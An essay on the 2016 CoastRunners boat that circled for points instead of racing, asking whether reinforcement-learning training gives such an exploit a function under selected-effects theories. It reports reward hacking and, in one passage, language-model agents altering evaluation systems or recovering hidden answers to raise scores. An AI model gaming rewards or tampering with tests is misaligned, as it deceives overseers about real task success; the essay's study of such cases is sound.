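# The CoastRunners boat and other early reinforcement-learning exploits: does training give an unwanted behavior a function?

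## The boat that circled instead of finishing the race

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The program ended up driving in circles and collecting points instead of finishing the race. The case has become a standard example of a machine-learning system that satisfies its objective as written but doesn't do what its designers intended.

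The boat's circling also bears on the question, from the philosophy of biology, of what gives a thing a function. According to selected-effects theories, a trait's function is the effect for which earlier instances of the trait were selected. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept earlier hearts, and the animals that had them, alive. Training a program by reward also favors some behaviors over others according to their past results, so the circling might have a function even though nobody at OpenAI wanted the boat to circle.

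Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* on 21 December 2016. Most people who play CoastRunners take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for comparing learning systems on racing games, assuming that a high score would go together with finishing the race.

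Instead of finishing the race, the trained agent (a program that acts in some environment) steered its boat into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets. Targets in CoastRunners reappear some time after a boat hits them, and each circle brought the boat back just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. The agent still scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

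Seven months later, Amodei added some details in an interview with Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. The boat could earn points only by hitting targets, and OpenAI could not change this because it was programmed into the game. Hitting a target also gave the boat a burst of speed, which helped it reach the next target sooner. Amodei called the loop "the correct solution" in one sense, since it is how a player gets the most points.

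### What the report leaves out

Whether the loop has a function in the selected-effects sense depends on its history: what the agent did before, what the loop replaced, and how. Clark and Amodei do not name the learning algorithm, give the length of training or the number of runs, or describe how the loop first appeared. They write of a single agent. If twenty separate runs had all ended in the lagoon, that would be good evidence that the points led the agents there, but a single run leaves more room for luck. It would also help to know what ended a game for a boat that never crossed the finish line, and how many people's scores went into the human average.

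OpenAI's other writings from that month give a little more detail about its training methods. The company trained the boat on Universe, a software platform that let a program play ordinary computer games by reading the pixels on the screen and sending key presses and mouse movements. In *Universe* (2016), which announced the platform, OpenAI reported that it had applied reinforcement learning to several racing games written in Flash, a format for small browser games. It said the standard practice was to start from scratch and let an agent act at random through tens of millions of trials. But it had also found it very useful to begin with behavioral cloning, in which the network imitates recordings of human play before learning from reward. In *Building Better AI with Kongregate Games*, an article for game developers, Clark describes starting with imitation as OpenAI's practice with its Universe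 agents and mentions training times of several hours per game.

An agent that began with random steering may never have finished a race, and the loop would have replaced aimless driving and other ways of hitting targets. If the agent began by imitating people, it would have raced first and later switched to the loop. Clark and Amodei list learning from demonstrations among the possible remedies, reasoning that an agent that imitates people would head for the finish. This suggests that their boat didn't start that way but doesn't prove it, since a short period of imitation followed by long training on points could also have led to circling in the lagoon.

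Amodei also told Wiblin that training on Universe used many "workers", which applied the algorithm at the same time but out of step with one another. Neither Clark nor Amodei says that OpenAI trained the boat this way, but if it did, several copies of the boat were probably playing at once, and copies matter a good deal in some theories of function.

### Two later retellings

Later writers have filled in the story, and two of their additions are wrong in ways that matter here.

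Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post for the AI company DeepMind, write that the agent received a "shaping reward" for hitting the blocks along the track. A shaping reward is an extra reward that a designer adds for intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn. It can change which behavior earns the most reward unless it is potential-based. In the simplest potential-based version, the designer assigns every position a number, then adds any rise in that number to the agent's reward and subtracts any fall. A boat that circles back to where it began gains nothing from the loop, because the rises and falls cancel. The CoastRunners targets give a reward on every hit and nothing is subtracted on the way round, so the shaping reward is a fair explanation of why the boat circled.

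The points for hitting targets were part of the game's own score, not a bonus OpenAI added to supplement a reward for finishing. On Amodei's account, a boat earned nothing for crossing the line, so finishing, as such, never affected how the program changed during training. The story of a shaping reward is therefore misleading as history. It suggests that the training process was aimed at the finish and went astray because of a careless bonus, when only the researchers had that aim.

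The other error is calling CoastRunners an Atari game. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) do so in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 such cases in which they set out to verify the historical accuracy of the anecdotes. They also place the game in the Arcade Learning Environment, a research suite of Atari 2600 games. CoastRunners was almost certainly a browser game. OpenAI ran it on Universe, which also hosted Atari games, but in the description of the screenshot in OpenAI's post it is described as a web game. Amodei also distinguished Universe's Flash racing games from DeepMind's earlier work on Atari when he explained Universe to Wiblin.

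With an Atari game, the training program can read the score directly from the game's memory. With browser games it usually could not, so OpenAI built a neural network that read the digits off the screen and passed the result on as the reward. The reward that shaped the boat's behavior was therefore probably this network's reading of the on-screen score, which could be wrong. In a later account of its game software, OpenAI conceded that Universe had often been unreliable because it detected the state of a game from the screen.

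### How training by reward works

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, without showing it the right moves. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts it so that actions followed by higher rewards become more common.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used, the policy is a neural network, a long calculation whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. On Universe, the network took an image of the screen as input and produced a choice of keys. The reward is the number that the training program receives after each step, here a gain in the score. An episode is one run of the task from start to end, such as one game. Early in training, the parameters are more or less arbitrary, unless the agent has first imitated people,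 so the boat lurches about and hits some targets by chance.

What happens next depends on the algorithm. Many algorithms use a policy gradient. The training program takes an action that the agent chose, works out which small change in the parameters would have made that action more probable in that situation, and makes the change in proportion to the reward that followed:

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

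θ is the policy's parameters, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* in situation *s*. R is the reward that followed, α is a small number that sets the step size, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more probable.

Suppose, for example, that at the mouth of the lagoon the policy turns in with a probability of 10 percent and otherwise drives past. A single parameter, the logarithm of the odds of turning in, controls the choice, and α is 0.5. In one game the boat turns in and hits three targets, for a reward of 3. The formula raises the probability of turning in to about 30 percent. A second visit with the same result raises it to about 55 percent. Driving past also becomes more likely if it leads to targets, so the effect of training depends on how much reward tends to follow each choice. The calculation does not include the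 finish line. A real network has far more parameters, and a single update to them changes what the agent does in many situations at once.

Clark and Amodei do not say whether the boat's algorithm was of this type. Other algorithms learn to estimate how much reward each action will bring and choose actions based on those estimates. Nobody described how the loop developed, so any account is a guess. With either method, it seems unlikely that random steering produced the whole loop at once, because timing a circle to the reappearance of three targets takes some precision. More likely, the boat hit a target in the lagoon by chance, then learned to return, and then learned to time its circuit, with each stage earning a little more reward than the last.

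An exploit is a behavior that earns high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Amodei calls this reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues call it specification gaming, and by 2020 they had collected around 60 examples. They blame the task specification rather than the learning algorithm, which they think worked as it should.

Researchers were still documenting exploits in 2026. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), an agent in a boat race on a five-by-five grid discovers a comparable trick when it trains only on the points. Most of the newer cases involve language models that carry out long tasks on a computer. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work, language models searched every trial for attempts to raise the score without doing the work, such as altering the evaluation system or recovering hidden answers.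 The benchmark's developers checked by hand every finding they counted. In December the security startup Gray Swan published rates of such behavior ranging from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

### Pumping, noise and failure

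A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Most people would call the pumping its function and the noise a side effect, but it is harder than it looks to say why. The difference seems to be that animals have hearts because hearts pump, and the noise comes with the pumping. Frequency doesn't explain the difference, because a healthy heart thumps as regularly as it pumps. Usefulness doesn't fully explain it either, because the noise is still a side effect when a doctor listens to it with a stethoscope to check a patient's heart.

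A heart can also fail. During ventricular fibrillation it quivers and moves hardly any blood, and people say something has gone wrong because pumping is still its function. A kidney doesn't pump blood either, but it isn't malfunctioning, because pumping isn't its function. A thing malfunctions only if it fails to perform a function it has. It can do something unwelcome without malfunctioning, as when the heart of a rat in a granary works perfectly but the farmer wants it to stop.

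The boat's behavior fits more than one of these descriptions. The circling may be like the pumping, in that it earned points, the points led the training program to strengthen it, and the finished agent circles for that reason. In that case the boat, like the rat's heart, is doing what it is there to do, even though its makers are dismayed. Or training may have favored only hitting targets, with the circling coming along as a side effect, as the fires and collisions presumably did. OpenAI's researchers, however, wanted an agent that could race. If a made thing's function is whatever its makers intended, the boat is a racing program that does not work, closer to the quivering heart than to the healthy one.

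Clark and Amodei were writing about how to specify goals safely and did not discuss function. But their example lets us ask whether circling is the boat's function, as pumping is the heart's, or a by-product, like the noise the heart makes.

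## What selected-effects accounts of function require

A theory of function should distinguish the heart's function of pumping blood from side effects such as the noise it makes, and it should allow for hearts that malfunction. Garson (2016) adds, in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, that a theory should account for how biologists use functions in explanations. When Tim Caro and colleagues argued in 2014 that the function of zebra stripes is to deter biting flies, they meant to explain why zebras have stripes.

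Selected-effects theories explain a zebra's stripes by what stripes did for earlier zebras. Those stripes deterred flies, striped zebras left more offspring than plain ones, and today's zebras have stripes partly for that reason. The explanation has to refer to earlier zebras because a zebra must have stripes before they can deter a fly. Similarly, points from earlier games might explain why the boat turns into the lagoon, but the points it earns there after the turn can't.

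### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

The philosopher Larry Wright gave the idea its modern form in his 1973 article "Functions". On his account, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is a result of X's being there. The heart's pumping meets both conditions, but its thumping meets only the second.

Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits part of Wright's success to a looser idea of explanation. Earlier philosophers such as Carl Hempel had treated an explanation as an argument whose premises make its conclusion certain, or at least highly probable. The usefulness of pumping blood doesn't imply that animals must have hearts, so it was hard to see how a function could explain anything. Wright required only that an explanation make some of the alternatives less likely.

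For the boat's loop to have the function of earning points, Wright's formula requires only that the trained boat circles because circling earns points, and that the points result from the circling. But the formula also gives functions to things that merely happen to keep themselves going, as Christopher Boorse pointed out in 1976 with an example about a gas hose.

A scientist connects a laser to a supply of chlorine with a rubber hose, and the hose splits. The scientist notices the leak but passes out from the gas before they can repair it. The split is still there because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a result of the split. On Wright's formula, the function of the split is therefore to release chlorine. Hardly anyone would accept that, because the split is an accident that happens to disable the person who would have repaired it.

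Godfrey-Smith adapts Boorse's cases into one without people. A small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger rock, and the current would wash the small rock away if it didn't. Holding up the larger rock explains why the small rock is there, but it isn't the small rock's function.

The gas explains why the split in the hose has lasted but not how it appeared. That is not enough to deny the split a function, because the same is true of many things that do have functions. The first striped zebra presumably got its stripes by mutation, and deterring flies explains why stripes then spread and lasted. Wright's formula therefore needs some other restriction to exclude the hose.

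### Millikan's families of copies

On Ruth Millikan's account in her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, a thing with a function must belong to a line of copies, and selection must have favored that line because of the effect in question. She called a function of this kind a direct proper function. Millikan (2021) explains in *Biofunctions* that she meant "proper" in the sense of the Latin *proprius*, "one's own", rather than "correct" or "respectable".

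Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks*, sets out the definition in steps, starting with copying. Roughly, B is a copy of A in some respect if B resembles A in that respect because of A, so that if A had been different, B would have been correspondingly different. A photocopy passes this test because if the original page had carried other marks, so would the copy. The test has to be applied one property at a time, because a photocopier doesn't usually transfer the thickness of the paper or what is on the back.

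Copying requires more than resemblance, as Millikan's example of a left arm shows. A child's left arm looks much like its parents' left arms but isn't a copy of them, because the child would still have two arms if both parents had lost their left arms in childhood. The child's genes, however, are copies of its parents' genes, because a different gene in the parent would have meant a different gene in the child.

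A reproductively established family is a set of things that share some feature through repeated copying from the same model or models. Photocopies of one page form such a family, and so do the corresponding genes of two brothers. Hearts are not copies of one another, but Millikan counts them as a family indirectly, because copied genes produce them and one function of those genes is to produce hearts that pump. A malformed heart still belongs to the family if the genes produced it in roughly the usual way.

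### The three clauses of the definition

Millikan's definition applies to an item whose family has some characteristic feature, which she calls its character. For hearts this might be a certain arrangement of chambers and valves. An effect is a direct proper function of the item if:

1. certain ancestors of the item had this effect;
2. the effect correlated with the character, across a group that included those ancestors and other things without the character, partly because the character directly caused the effect;
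3. one legitimate explanation of why the item exists refers to this correlation, either because it led directly to the copying of the item or because it explains why the family spread.

The first clause excludes anything that lacks the right ancestors. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives the extreme case. Suppose scattered molecules came together by accident and formed an exact double of a living person. The double's heart would pump as well as anyone's, but pumping wouldn't be its function, because no earlier heart contributed to its existence. Millikan compares the many people who find this hard to believe to people who mistake fool's gold for gold. She also points out that nothing nearly as complex as the double has ever appeared without the right sort of history, so in practice a well-organized body is a reliable sign of such a history.

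Roloff notes in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that the first occurrence of a trait generally has no selected-effects function, however useful it is. But if the mechanism that produced the trait has a suitable function of its own, the trait can get a derived proper function from it.

The second clause requires a comparison. If 95 of every 100 hearts with a certain structure pump enough blood, but only 60 of every 100 hearts with other structures do, then the structure correlates with pumping. If every heart had always had the same structure, there would be no other structure to compare it with, and the clause would not be satisfied.

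Millikan had cyclical processes in mind here. In the water cycle, evaporation leads to clouds, clouds to rain, and rain to more water that can evaporate, so each stage has effects that help explain why the cycle continues. Roloff argues that the copying requirement already excludes this case, because a peculiarity of one round doesn't reappear in the next. The Earth's orbit is harder to exclude. If the Earth's position and speed had been different last year, they would have been correspondingly different this year, so by Millikan's test each year's motion is a copy of the last. But the motion has had no rivals, and without them there is no correlation and therefore no function.

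The split in the hose lacks a function for much the same reason. It is the same split at noon as at eleven, not a copy. Even if we called it a copy, by analogy with the orbit, Boorse's story contains no harmless splits that the scientist repaired, so there was no selection among splits. A laboratory full of leaking hoses would be a harder case, especially for Garson's wider theory, which lets a thing acquire a function by outlasting its rivals.

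The heart's noise satisfies the first two clauses. Earlier hearts thumped, their structure made them thump, and hearts built differently may well have thumped less. But it fails the third, because the noise isn't why the genes for such hearts spread.

In *Functional analysis* (1975), Cummins argued against the idea that a trait's effects explain why it is there. In his view, an animal has a heart because its genetic program built one. Millikan replies that nothing has a single cause. If some of the animal's ancestors survived because their hearts pumped blood, then pumping is part of the reason that the animal and its heart exist.

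The same objection can be made about a trained program. The boat circles because of the numbers in its network, and anyone who knew those numbers could predict its steering without knowing about points. But this doesn't explain why training produced those numbers rather than others.

In his causal-role theory, Cummins defines a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. This definition doesn't refer to history, so it explains how the system works but not why the part is there.

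### Selection for and selection of

The same structure makes the heart both pump and thump, so any process that favored that structure favored hearts that do both. Here it helps to use the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *for* a property and selection *of* the things that have it.

In a 1984 essay, quoted on the blog Hodges' Model (2017), Sober explains the distinction between "selection of" and "selection for" with his son's toy, a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs. The discs have holes that get smaller from the top disc to the bottom one. Balls of different sizes start at the top, and after a good shaking the smallest have fallen to the bottom and the others have stopped at various levels above. Balls of the same size also have the same color, and the smallest are black. The black balls reach the bottom because they are small, so there is selection for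 smallness but not for blackness. There is selection of both the small balls and the black balls, since they are the same balls.

*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection for a trait from selection of a trait in biology. A trait is selected for in a population if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better than they would with the alternatives present in that population. There is selection of a trait if organisms that have it survive and reproduce better on average than those that lack it, whatever the reason.

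Sober was replying to Jerry Fodor, who doubted that nature could settle which of two traits selection was for. A person picking out balls can intend to select for size, but natural selection has no intentions. Fodor thought that without intentions, only a law about which traits are fitter could settle the matter, and that there were no such laws. Sober thinks there are, once the environment is specified, but his more basic answer is that causes settle which trait was selected for. Fodor discusses a version of the toy in which a filter with round holes lets through round red marbles and stops square ones of other colors. He accepts that a round green marble would also have gone through, had there been one. So the filter sorts for shape, even though every marble that passes is red.

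The green marble example also suggests investigating real cases by separating two properties that normally occur together and checking which one still makes a difference.

Millikan holds that most biological traits have a series of proper functions, each of which helps to bring about the next. A heart contracts, which moves blood, which carries oxygen to the tissues. Earlier hearts did all of these things, and all of them help to explain why there are hearts now, but thumping isn't a step in that series.

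### Neander, Godfrey-Smith and recent selection

Karen Neander, another early defender of selected-effects theories, tied functions more closely to biology than Millikan did. In 1991, she defined the function of an organism's part as whatever parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and that caused natural selection to favor the genotype that produces the part. Read strictly, this definition excludes the boat because a game-playing program has no genotype.

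Neander was analyzing what modern biologists mean by "function". Critics objected that William Harvey identified the function of the heart in the seventeenth century without knowing anything about natural selection. Neander could answer that her analysis isn't about what Harvey had in mind, because he wasn't a modern biologist.

Millikan answers the same critics differently. She offers her definition as a theory of what functions are, just as "water is H2O" is a theory of what water is, and people could talk about water before anyone knew its chemistry. She also intended the definition to cover learned behaviors, customs, words and tools as well as organs. By her definition, whether a trained program's behavior has a function depends on its history, not on whether biologists would use the word "function" for it.

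Godfrey-Smith accepts Millikan's lines of copies but asks for recent selection. He defines functions as the effects that have maintained a trait during recent natural selection, whatever first established it. For example, sight explains why cave fish descended from fish in sunlit rivers came to have eyes. But if the cave fish have lived in the dark for long enough, sight has not maintained their eyes recently, and seeing may no longer be the eyes' function. Neander reached a similar view in a 2012 article with Alexander Rosenberg, which divides lines of descent at the points where selection pressures change.

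Godfrey-Smith also admits that requiring copies has a drawback. Fred Dretske had argued that when an animal learns, an internal state can come to control a movement because of what that state indicates about the world. This fits Wright's original formula well. But Godfrey-Smith thinks it is very hard to see the state as the latest in a line of copies whose earlier members did the same job. A similar doubt applies to a boat that learns its loop during a single training run.

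Theorists also differ over whether a trait must have had competitors. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, separates strong versions of the historical theory from weak ones. Strong versions require that selection favored the trait over some alternative. Weak versions require only that the trait helped ancestors to reproduce and so to pass it on, even if all of them had it.

### Three conditions for the boat's loop

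Apart from these differences, the accounts in Millikan's tradition share three conditions:

- History: earlier instances of the thing had the effect.
- Reproduction: the present instance is a copy of the earlier ones, or comes from something that belongs to a line of copies.
- Contribution: the effect helps to explain why this line continued, and on most versions why it did better than its rivals.

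None of these philosophers discusses CoastRunners in the works described here, so applying the conditions to the boat means going beyond what they wrote.

To meet the history condition, the boat must have circled during training, and its circling must have hit the targets and raised the score. The first circle that did this had no function by that route, however many points it earned. Like Millikan's double, a network whose randomly drawn weights happened to match the trained network's exactly would lack this history, so its circling would have no function by that route either.

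For Godfrey-Smith, the later part of training would matter most. If the boat first circled because its untrained network kept pressing the same key, but continued because circling earned points, the points would be what mattered to the function of circling. OpenAI's disappointment wouldn't matter either way. Garson stresses that on a selected-effects theory, a thing's function doesn't depend on anyone's present goals or values, even if someone's choices were part of the selection process.

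The reproduction condition is hard to apply without first deciding what counts as a copy. The copies could be single laps of the lagoon, the agent's tendency to circle, or the parameters that produce this tendency. In each case, later instances must resemble earlier ones because of what the earlier ones were like. For example, if the boat had circled in the opposite direction during training, it should have circled that way afterwards too.

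Successive laps within one game are poor evidence of this. Each lap ends where the next begins, but so does each of the Earth's orbits around the Sun. The same network also steers every lap, so the laps may resemble one another because they have a common source rather than because one is copied from another. It is better to look between games, when the training program changed the policy in response to what the boat had done.

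The contribution condition requires that circling earned more than other things the agent did, that some feature of the circling caused the difference, and that the difference helps explain why the trained agent circles. Strong versions count only alternatives the agent actually tried, so racing is a rival only if the boat sometimes finished a race during training. If it never did, the lower score for finishing a race played no part in the outcome. On a weak version, it would be enough that the points from circling helped keep the circling going.

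Circling could have a function without having eliminated every other behavior. Garson mentions the ruff, a wading bird in which about 1 percent of the males look like females. Selection can keep a trait at a level that low, and the unusual features of these males still have functions. Similarly, a behavior that an agent shows in only a few games could have a function, provided its effects explain why it occurs at all.

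The circling came with fires, collisions and driving the wrong way, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which of these features training favored. Researchers might find out with an experiment like Fodor's green marble. They could train new agents on a version of the game in which boats never catch fire, and others on a version in which targets don't reappear after being hit. If the agents learned to circle in the first version but not in the second, that would be good evidence that training selected for hitting targets that reappear, and not for burning. Clark and Amodei report no such experiment.

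## The case that learning by reward gives the loop a function

An animal can learn to do something because of the effects that behavior had earlier in its life. A rat that has found food by pressing a lever, for example, presses it more often afterwards. If this kind of history can give lever pressing a function, the boat's loop is a strong candidate for having one too, because OpenAI's training also made behavior that earned points more likely.

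### Skinner's second kind of selection

The psychologist B. F. Skinner called this kind of learning operant conditioning. A reinforcer is a consequence, such as the rat's food, that makes the behavior before it more likely. In *Selection by Consequences* (1981), he treats operant conditioning as the second of three kinds of selection. Natural selection shapes species, operant conditioning shapes the behavior of individuals, and the third kind shapes cultures through practices that help a group survive. In each case variants arise first, and their consequences determine which ones last.

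Unlike the other two kinds, operant conditioning is fast enough to watch. An experimenter can build a complicated behavior by reinforcing closer and closer approximations to it. The boat probably also learned its loop in stages, but the game's targets supplied the reinforcement at each stage.

Skinner thought that learned behavior could be bad for the animal. Evolution made food reinforcing, and as a result animals also learn to eat things that harm them. He allowed that selection by consequences also occurs in machines made by living things, and he mentioned that people could program a computer to model operant conditioning.

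Skinner denied that pressing the lever is *for* getting food. In his view, the present consequences of a learned behavior only resemble the past consequences that shaped it, and he wanted to replace talk of purpose with talk of history. Selected-effects theorists accept the same history but think that such a history makes claims about function true. Skinner's work therefore supports the idea that reward selects behavior, but concluding that the loop has a function also requires a theory of function.

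In a passage from *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), extracted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, Skinner also observes that reinforcement cannot strengthen a response that has already happened. Reinforcement changes the future probability of responses of the same class. This suggests looking for a function in the boat's tendency to circle rather than in any one lap.

### How a learned behavior can have a function and still be a mistake

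David Papineau, another defender of selected-effects theories, was among the first to count learning as a source of new functions. In his 1987 book *Reality and Representation*, he proposed that a feature is present in order to produce an effect if some past selection process favored it for producing that effect. This definition does not refer to genes or generations. Papineau considers learning a selection process, so he thinks what an animal learns can have a function of its own, not only one inherited from the learning mechanism.

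This matters to Garson and Papineau because they explain what mental states represent by the functions of those states (*Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, 2019). But people can think about traffic lights and microwave ovens, and evolution can't have selected any part of the brain for dealing with those. If learning creates functions within a lifetime, those functions can explain such thoughts. This is a good reason to accept that learning creates functions, but only for someone who already explains representation by function.

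Artiga (2010), in *Learning and Selection Processes*, argues more directly from the conditions for a function. He requires variation, replication, and an interaction with the environment that makes some variants replicate more than others. In his example, a rat is in a box with a light and a lever, and pressing the lever yields food only when the light is on. The rat presses the lever by chance while the light is on and gets food. After a few more lucky presses, it reliably presses the lever when the light is on. Artiga counts the different things the rat tries as variation, its repeating an action as replication, and the food as the interaction with the environment. He concludes that the rat is supposed to press the lever when the light comes on.

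The philosopher Carolyn Price argued that learning creates no new functions and only develops functions that evolution has already supplied. If learning did create new functions, she thought, there would be no such thing as learning the wrong lesson. Artiga illustrates the problem with two mice. Frederick eats a leaf of aconite, a poisonous plant, falls ill and avoids it from then on. Natasha eats blackberries after acid rain has fallen on them, falls ill and avoids blackberries from then on, although they are the most nutritious fruit in her diet. Natasha would have been better off not learning this, but the learning process can't account for the difference between the mice, because it was the same in both.

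Artiga agrees with Price about the mice. Their aversions come from a mechanism that evolved to keep animals away from poison, and Natasha's aversion fails to do that. But he thinks Eric is different, because levers and lights played no part in the evolution of rats. The only relevant rule that evolution gave Eric is to do whatever brings reinforcement, and Artiga regards this as equivalent to a rule for acquiring new functions. Eric's history in the box, rather than evolution, determined whether he would press a lever or turn somersaults. Eric can still learn the wrong thing, because the learning mechanism also has the more remote function of increasing the animal's fitness, and what he learns may not do that.

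On Artiga's account, a behavior can acquire a function through learning and still be a mistake by the standard of the mechanism that produced it. The boat's loop could likewise have the function of earning points and still be a mistake by the standard of what OpenAI was using the training program to achieve. Artiga does not apply his account this way, since he limits his claims to evolution and animal learning and leaves artifacts aside. A training program also has no fitness to increase, so the designers' purpose would have to replace fitness, the standard used in Eric's case.

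### Shea's list of stabilizing processes

The philosopher Nicholas Shea reaches a similar conclusion without having to show that learning works like natural selection. In *Functions for Representation*, Shea (2018) starts with Wright's formula and agrees that it includes too much, such as the leaking hose and the rock in the stream. But he doubts that any single condition will exclude the right cases, so he lists the processes that can give something a function.

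For Shea, an output is a "stabilized function" of a system if producing it has done at least one of these things, and done so systematically:

1. contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it;
2. contributed, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce it;
3. contributed directly to the system's persistence, where the system is an organism.

The rock meets none of the conditions, because it has not evolved, does not learn and is not an organism. The word "systematically" excludes flukes. For example, if another boat had once bumped the agent's boat into a target, the bump would not have begun to acquire a function.

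Shea groups these processes because, in nature, they tend to occur together with systems that achieve the same result in varied circumstances and with internal mechanisms suited to achieving it. This is his defense against the objection that a list avoids saying what its members have in common. He aims to explain mental representation and says he is not analyzing biological function, so his account does not explain what biologists mean by "function." But it does give a reason for treating learning and evolution alike when explaining why a system does what it does.

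On this account, learning is enough to give a behavior a function, even when the behavior harms the animal. Shea describes a rat that learns to press a lever that sends an electric current to the reward centers of its own brain. Pressing the lever does nothing for the rat's survival and puts it at an evolutionary disadvantage, but the behavior still acquires a new function. This is the closest Shea comes to describing an exploit. He also thinks that an explanation by learning need not say why the reinforcer reinforces. If people in an experiment press a key because pressing it has earned them points, that explains the pressing, whatever made them care about points. Likewise, one can explain the boat's circling by the points it earned without explaining why OpenAI used points as the reward.

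Shea reserves "task function" for outputs that are also robust, meaning that the system produces them in response to a range of inputs and succeeds in a range of conditions. The boat kept scoring even though it repeatedly caught fire and ran into other boats, which is some evidence of robustness, so hitting targets is probably a task function of the trained boat. The evidence would be better if Clark and Amodei had reported what the agent did when its boat started elsewhere on the course. Finishing the race probably isn't a task function, even though OpenAI hoped the boat would do it. Shea's definition allows intentional design in place of learning but still requires robustness, and the trained boat shows no sign that it can finish reliably.

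### Butlin on functions and goals

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Patrick Butlin applies these ideas to deep reinforcement learning. He asks whether researchers are right to call programs trained by reward "agents" when they don't use the word for programs such as spam filters. He compares two neural networks from roughly the same period. AlexNet sorts images into 1,000 categories, while DQN (Deep Q-Network) plays Atari games and learns from the score.

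AlexNet learned from labeled examples, which researchers call supervised learning. It assigned a probability to each category for an image, and its training program then adjusted the network to make the correct label more probable. AlexNet's answers did not affect which image came next. After each move, DQN received the change in the score and the next screen, which depended partly on that move. Nobody told it which move was correct. A move that earned nothing could still be the best one if it led to more points later.

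DQN can learn this because it estimates how much reward will eventually follow each action, not just the immediate reward. Suppose a boat trained with DQN can turn into the lagoon, which scores nothing immediately, or drive past and hit a target for one point. It currently estimates that three more points will follow inside the lagoon but only one more along the course. If it counts later points at 90 percent of their value, turning in is worth 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and driving past is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The training program moves the network's estimates toward these figures, and the boat comes to prefer turning in even though driving past scores more at first. In this way, credit for a reward passes back step by step to the actions that made it possible.

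Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, and he thinks it is what makes DQN an agent. Learning from reward is not enough to make a program an agent. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best also learns from reward, but its choices don't change the situation it faces next.

Both networks nevertheless have features with functions. Training preserves combinations of parameters that have the right effects and alters those that don't, whether the standard is a label or a score. So a pattern of activity that makes AlexNet label pandas correctly can have that function, just as a heart has the function of pumping. But neither AlexNet nor a heart has a goal, because Butlin attributes goals to whole systems that have learned to act for the sake of greater reward over an episode. He means that such a system's history sets a standard by which its actions as a whole succeed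 or fail, not that the system has its goal in mind, as a person might.

The boat resembles DQN in this respect. After it hits the three targets, it must drive round until they reappear and earns nothing on the way, so steering well there matters only because of the reward that follows. OpenAI didn't name its algorithm, but this matters little because Butlin applies his account to several algorithms besides DQN, including methods that plan with a learned model of the environment and methods that average the total reward that has followed each action. He doesn't discuss policy gradients, but the same reasoning covers any version that credits an action with the reward that follows during the rest of the game.

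Other philosophers have extended this approach to large language models, which learn to continue text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a model's internal states can refer to things in the world if training selected those states for carrying information about those things. Fine-tuning is important to their argument because it changes how a model responds based on people's ratings of its answers, and raters care whether an answer is true. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also argue that language models meet central conditions of theories that base representation on selection. Jumbly Grindrod doubts that fine-tuning can support so much of the argument. Fine-tuning follows a long stage in which the model only predicts the next word of existing text. Butlin denies that this earlier stage produces an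 agent, because the model's predictions have no effect on what it reads next. The boat's case is simpler, since OpenAI trained it on the results of its own play, even if a period of imitation came first.

### Five elements, and the function that results

Butlin finds five elements in any process of selection or learning that creates norms. He does not discuss CoastRunners, but all five are easy to find in the boat's training.

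| Element | Natural selection | The boat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An entity with features that can last or change | A population and its traits | The policy network and its parameters |
| An environment | The habitat | The game, with its targets and other boats |
| Inputs | The conditions that face a new generation | Images of the screen |
| Outputs that affect the environment | What organisms with those traits do | Key presses that steer the boat |
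| Feedback that determines which features last | The number of offspring | Points, as the training program reads them, and the next image |

On Butlin's account, a feature that lasts because of an effect has the function of producing that effect. The feature here is whatever in the network's parameters makes the boat circle. If it lasted because circling hit the targets as they reappeared and so added points, its function is to hit those targets and add points. The trained boat as a whole has the goal of getting as much reward as it can in a game, and driving into the lagoon is an action that serves this goal. Finishing the race is neither a function nor a goal, because crossing the line added nothing to the feedback.

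The argument is still conditional, because nobody has published a record of the training. But the agent learned from points, and its circuit was so well timed that it is hard to believe points had no influence on the circling.

In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Sam Ringer (2022) argues that we should think of reinforcement learning as selection and not as incentive. On this view, saying that the boat circles because it wants points, as a dog sits because it wants a biscuit, misdescribes how reinforcement learning usually works. The training program uses the score to adjust the network, but the network itself never receives it. Ringer compares this to telling a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing those that don't. Eventually there is a dog that sits on command, but no dog has ever had a biscuit. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a post that Ringer partly restates,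 suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater".

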